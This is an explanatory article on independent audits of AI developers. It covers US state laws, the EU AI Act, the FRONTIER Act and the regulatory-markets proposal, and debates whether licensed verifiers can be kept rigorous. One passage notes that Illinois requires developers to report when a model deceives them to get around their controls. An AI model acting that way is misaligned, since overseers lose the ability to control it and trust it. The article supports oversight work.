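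Applicants must describe their services and procedures but do not take an exam, so the register will probably exclude few sellers at first. Its effect on quality depends on whether the agency removes bad auditors. The agency can investigate when someone complains, much as New York City's department does under Local Law 144, but relying on complaints worked poorly there.

An exam would have a larger effect on price. Suppose 20 companies need an audit and auditors can complete 30 a year, so competition keeps fees close to cost. If an exam disqualified half the auditors, those remaining could complete only 15. Five companies would have to go without an audit, and the others might pay almost as much for one as the fine for not having it. The exam would be worthwhile only if it excluded the worse half of the auditors.

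### Other laws, bills and promises

The European Union's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a company can sell a high-risk AI system. For most high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, the company does the assessment itself, so the act creates less work for outside assessors than the general requirement might suggest. The company needs an outside body for some biometric systems, and often for AI in products that already require an outside check, such as lifts. The company chooses and pays that body.

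That work will also come later than planned. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates.

In the US Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's two lead authors, lists a civil penalty of up to $1m per violation per day under transparency and incident reporting. A developer that hid a serious incident for 60 days could owe $60m.

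The bill, which went to committee in July, would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including third-party audits. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would leave more protective state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame et al., *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

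Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his view that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

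President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Companies that signed it promised to appoint an auditor, but failing to do so would not be illegal.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who assesses | Duty or incentive | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
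| Illinois SB 315 | Law | An auditor the developer chooses | Yearly audit of the largest developers | From 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law | IVOs that the state designates | Voluntary, but an audit can count as evidence in court | Criteria due by 1 May 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Registered auditors | Auditors must register and follow independence rules | Compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
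| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties postponed | Usually the company itself, sometimes an outside body | Conformity assessment before sale | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | IVOs with a federal licence | Assessment of the largest developers every six months | None yet |
| White House Accord | Signed | An outside auditor | Voluntary promise | Signed 29 September 2026 |

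### Regulatory markets

The IVO bills resemble a proposal called regulatory markets, in which companies buy regulation from private firms that the government licenses. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set it out in a 2023 paper, *Regulatory Markets*. It would work in five steps:

1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, but not how companies should achieve them.
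2. It licenses private regulators whose methods seem likely to deliver those outcomes.
3. Each AI company has to choose one of the private regulators and pay for its services.
4. The private regulator writes detailed rules, inspects its clients and can penalise them.
5. The government monitors the results and takes away the licence of a regulator that fails to deliver them.

Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the expertise to write technical rules for AI and keep them current, while companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. Private regulators could raise money from investors, hire engineers and profit from inventing better methods. If one regulator demanded 300 pages of paperwork and another got the same result with an automated test, companies would switch to the second.

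Companies would also move to a regulator that asked for less. The proposal therefore works only if the government can measure the outcomes and is willing to revoke a licence, and if private regulators are independent of their clients. There also have to be enough regulators that companies have a choice and the government can close one without leaving its clients unregulated.

Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, wants a milder version. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of California's bill. Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that in Fathom's version, developers would join voluntarily in return for protection from some lawsuits. An IVO could not fine a developer. It could only refuse certification, and would then lose the developer's fees.

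### Freedman's case and Scholl's objection

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. In a statement on the FRONTIER Act, Fathom (2026) praises the bill for setting a single public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, without requiring one testing method by law. Verifiers would compete to improve their methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. Freedman also thinks independent verification can keep technical facts separate from political decisions.

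Keller Scholl, a policy analyst who studied the economics of AI at RAND, expects the verifiers to compete on speed and price instead. He points out that credit rating agencies also had government approval and still gave banks the ratings they wanted, because any penalty was years away. Penalties can also be small. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, faced a fine of $745,000.

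Scholl adds that customers may not correct the problem. People who buy a building usually want strict fire inspections because they could be caught in a fire. A company that buys AI might prefer a lightly checked model with more features, because much of the harm would fall on other people. He also doubts that verification can stay out of politics, since politicians fight over vaccines even though vaccines are safe.

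Some of this applies less to the FRONTIER Act than to the voluntary scheme Scholl criticises. Developers could not avoid assessment by staying out, and the government would set the standard. But if some IVOs interpreted "adequate" mitigation more loosely than others, developers would still have a reason to choose the more lenient ones.

Random assignment would prevent this, but Scholl argues that it would also remove the competition that is meant to improve the verifiers' methods. The government could keep some competition by giving more assignments to verifiers that had done better work. For example, if repeat tests showed that one verifier missed 5% of serious faults and another missed 20%, the first could get twice as many assignments the next year. Verifiers would then have a reason to improve, but would gain nothing by pleasing a developer.

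This would be hard to run for the largest developers. If six developers each had two assessments a year, four IVOs would share only 12 assignments. That is an average of three each, which is very little to judge a verifier on.

### Revoking a licence before a disaster

Freedman's argument requires the government to identify a careless IVO in time, which for catastrophic risks means before a catastrophe happens. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year if a careful IVO checks it, and a 3% chance if a careless one does. If each IVO has two clients, the careful IVO's clients have an 82% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the careless IVO's clients have a 54% chance. A decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that an IVO was careful, and the first strong evidence that it was careless might be a catastrophe.

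Outcomes are much more useful for judging IVOs when harm is common. Suppose two IVOs each approve 200 similar chatbots, and each year 5% of the careful IVO's chatbots cause a serious incident, compared with 10% of the careless one's. Over two years, the careful IVO's chatbots would cause 20 incidents on average and the careless one's would cause 40. That difference would usually be enough for the government to tell the IVOs apart, if companies reported the incidents.

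Freedman's case is therefore stronger for a bank's chatbot than for the most advanced models, but the FRONTIER Act applies to those models and to catastrophic risks. Kalkar and colleagues criticise this focus for neglecting more common harms and the needs of companies that use AI. Verifiers are hard to judge by rare disasters, which is another reason to start with ordinary products.

To revoke an IVO's licence before a catastrophe, the government would need to test the IVO. It could give each IVO a model in which government engineers have planted 20 faults. Suppose a careful IVO finds each fault 80% of the time, a careless one finds it 40% of the time, and the pass mark is 12. The careful IVO would fail about 1% of the time, and the careless one would pass about 6%. But planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, and an IVO might work harder if it recognised the test.

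Reports of near misses could also help identify poor assessors. Illinois will require developers to report when a model deceives them to get around their controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Several such reports about models that the same assessor had recently approved would be a good reason to examine its work. But Illinois doesn't license auditors, so it couldn't punish poor work by revoking a licence.

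California will be able to suspend an IVO, but the state has not provided for much of this evidence. The agency must consider conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence. SB 813 does not require repeat tests or planted faults. Each IVO must report yearly on its methods, governance and funding, but not on which systems it approved. From these reports alone, the agency could not tell which IVO had approved a dangerous chatbot.

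Verifiers also have to believe that the government would use its power. If three IVOs assessed all the leading developers and one lost its licence, the other two would have to take on its clients at short notice. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because they did not want to leave the market with even fewer. Smaller penalties, such as fines or fewer assignments, would be easier to impose and so more believable.

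Lawsuits could be another deterrent, but a draft federal bill released in June 2026 would have protected IVOs from being sued except for wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Under that draft, a merely careless IVO would have risked little beyond losing its licence.

Scholl's objection is persuasive if developers choose their verifiers and the government waits for results. It is weaker if the government assigns the verifiers and regularly tests them, but the laws passed so far do neither.

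### Who will do the Illinois audits

James and Chase Malackowski, co-founders of the AI assurance company AIQA Global, write in The Korea Times that Illinois has described "a profession that does not exist". The state does not license or register AI auditors and has no board to discipline them. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against written requirements, but they would need to add knowledge of advanced models. Evaluation laboratories understand the models but do not usually audit compliance, and many have research relationships with developers.

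The Malackowskis believe that the law forbids such relationships. That reading seems too strict, because the text bars a financial interest in the other party and does not mention research. METR, which accepts no payment from developers, could probably qualify if it learned to work to auditing standards or joined an accounting firm that already does.

The shortage of auditors may lead to weak audits rather than missing ones. An auditor must show competence, including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. A consultancy that had hired two engineers with that expertise could plausibly claim to qualify. A developer that wanted an easy audit could appoint that consultancy, and the public would still get a signed report on time.

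Even a well-qualified team may have blind spots. Kalkar and colleagues report that the small pool of evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff, and that the two groups tend to think alike about AI's risks. They suggest independent proficiency tests, like those forensic laboratories use to check their analysts' work, and teams that include experts on the settings where people use AI.

The Malackowskis see a hopeful precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 when an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical products. Product testing grew into a profession. But manufacturers brought out huge numbers of electrical products, while the Illinois law covers only a handful of developers. If six of them each paid $3m a year for audits, the market would be worth $18m. That might support a few specialist teams, but probably not a profession unless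 companies that use AI start to buy similar audits.

### Who helps write the rules, and who can afford them

Anthropic and OpenAI supported the Illinois law. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reported that lawmakers amended it in response to concerns from groups including Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information. In California, the working groups that advise on IVO standards must include engineers from competing AI companies.

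This does not show that developers weakened the rules, since their engineers know the models best and a rule written without them might require tests that nobody can run. But a large developer could use the same influence to make its own audits easier, or to make compliance too expensive for smaller rivals.

Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1bn in damage. That provision would not apply to a developer with a serious but less urgent fault. Fathom wants the government to be able to make developers fix such faults earlier.

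The effect on smaller rivals depends on whether audit costs rise with a company's size. A $10m audit would equal 0.02% of annual revenue for a developer that earned $50bn, but 10% for one that earned $100m. Illinois avoids the most disproportionate costs by exempting developers that earn $500m or less. The FRONTIER Act would also vary its duties by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

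A developer with little revenue can still train a dangerous model, and the exemption would let it do so without the audit its larger competitors need. Jagadeesan and colleagues showed how a looser safety limit of this kind can help a less careful newcomer win customers. A state could require audits of these developers too, and pay part of the fee so that the requirement doesn't drive them out of business.

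Small auditors may need help too. California can set registration fees that cover the cost of running its register. If the register cost $5m a year and 100 auditors split the cost equally, each would pay $50,000. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a two-person consultancy might not. Licensed accountants also have less to change, because AB 1405 accepts their profession's existing standards in place of its own rules on independence and reporting. If small specialists stayed out, developers would have fewer assessors to choose from, and the state would find it harder to remove a bad one.
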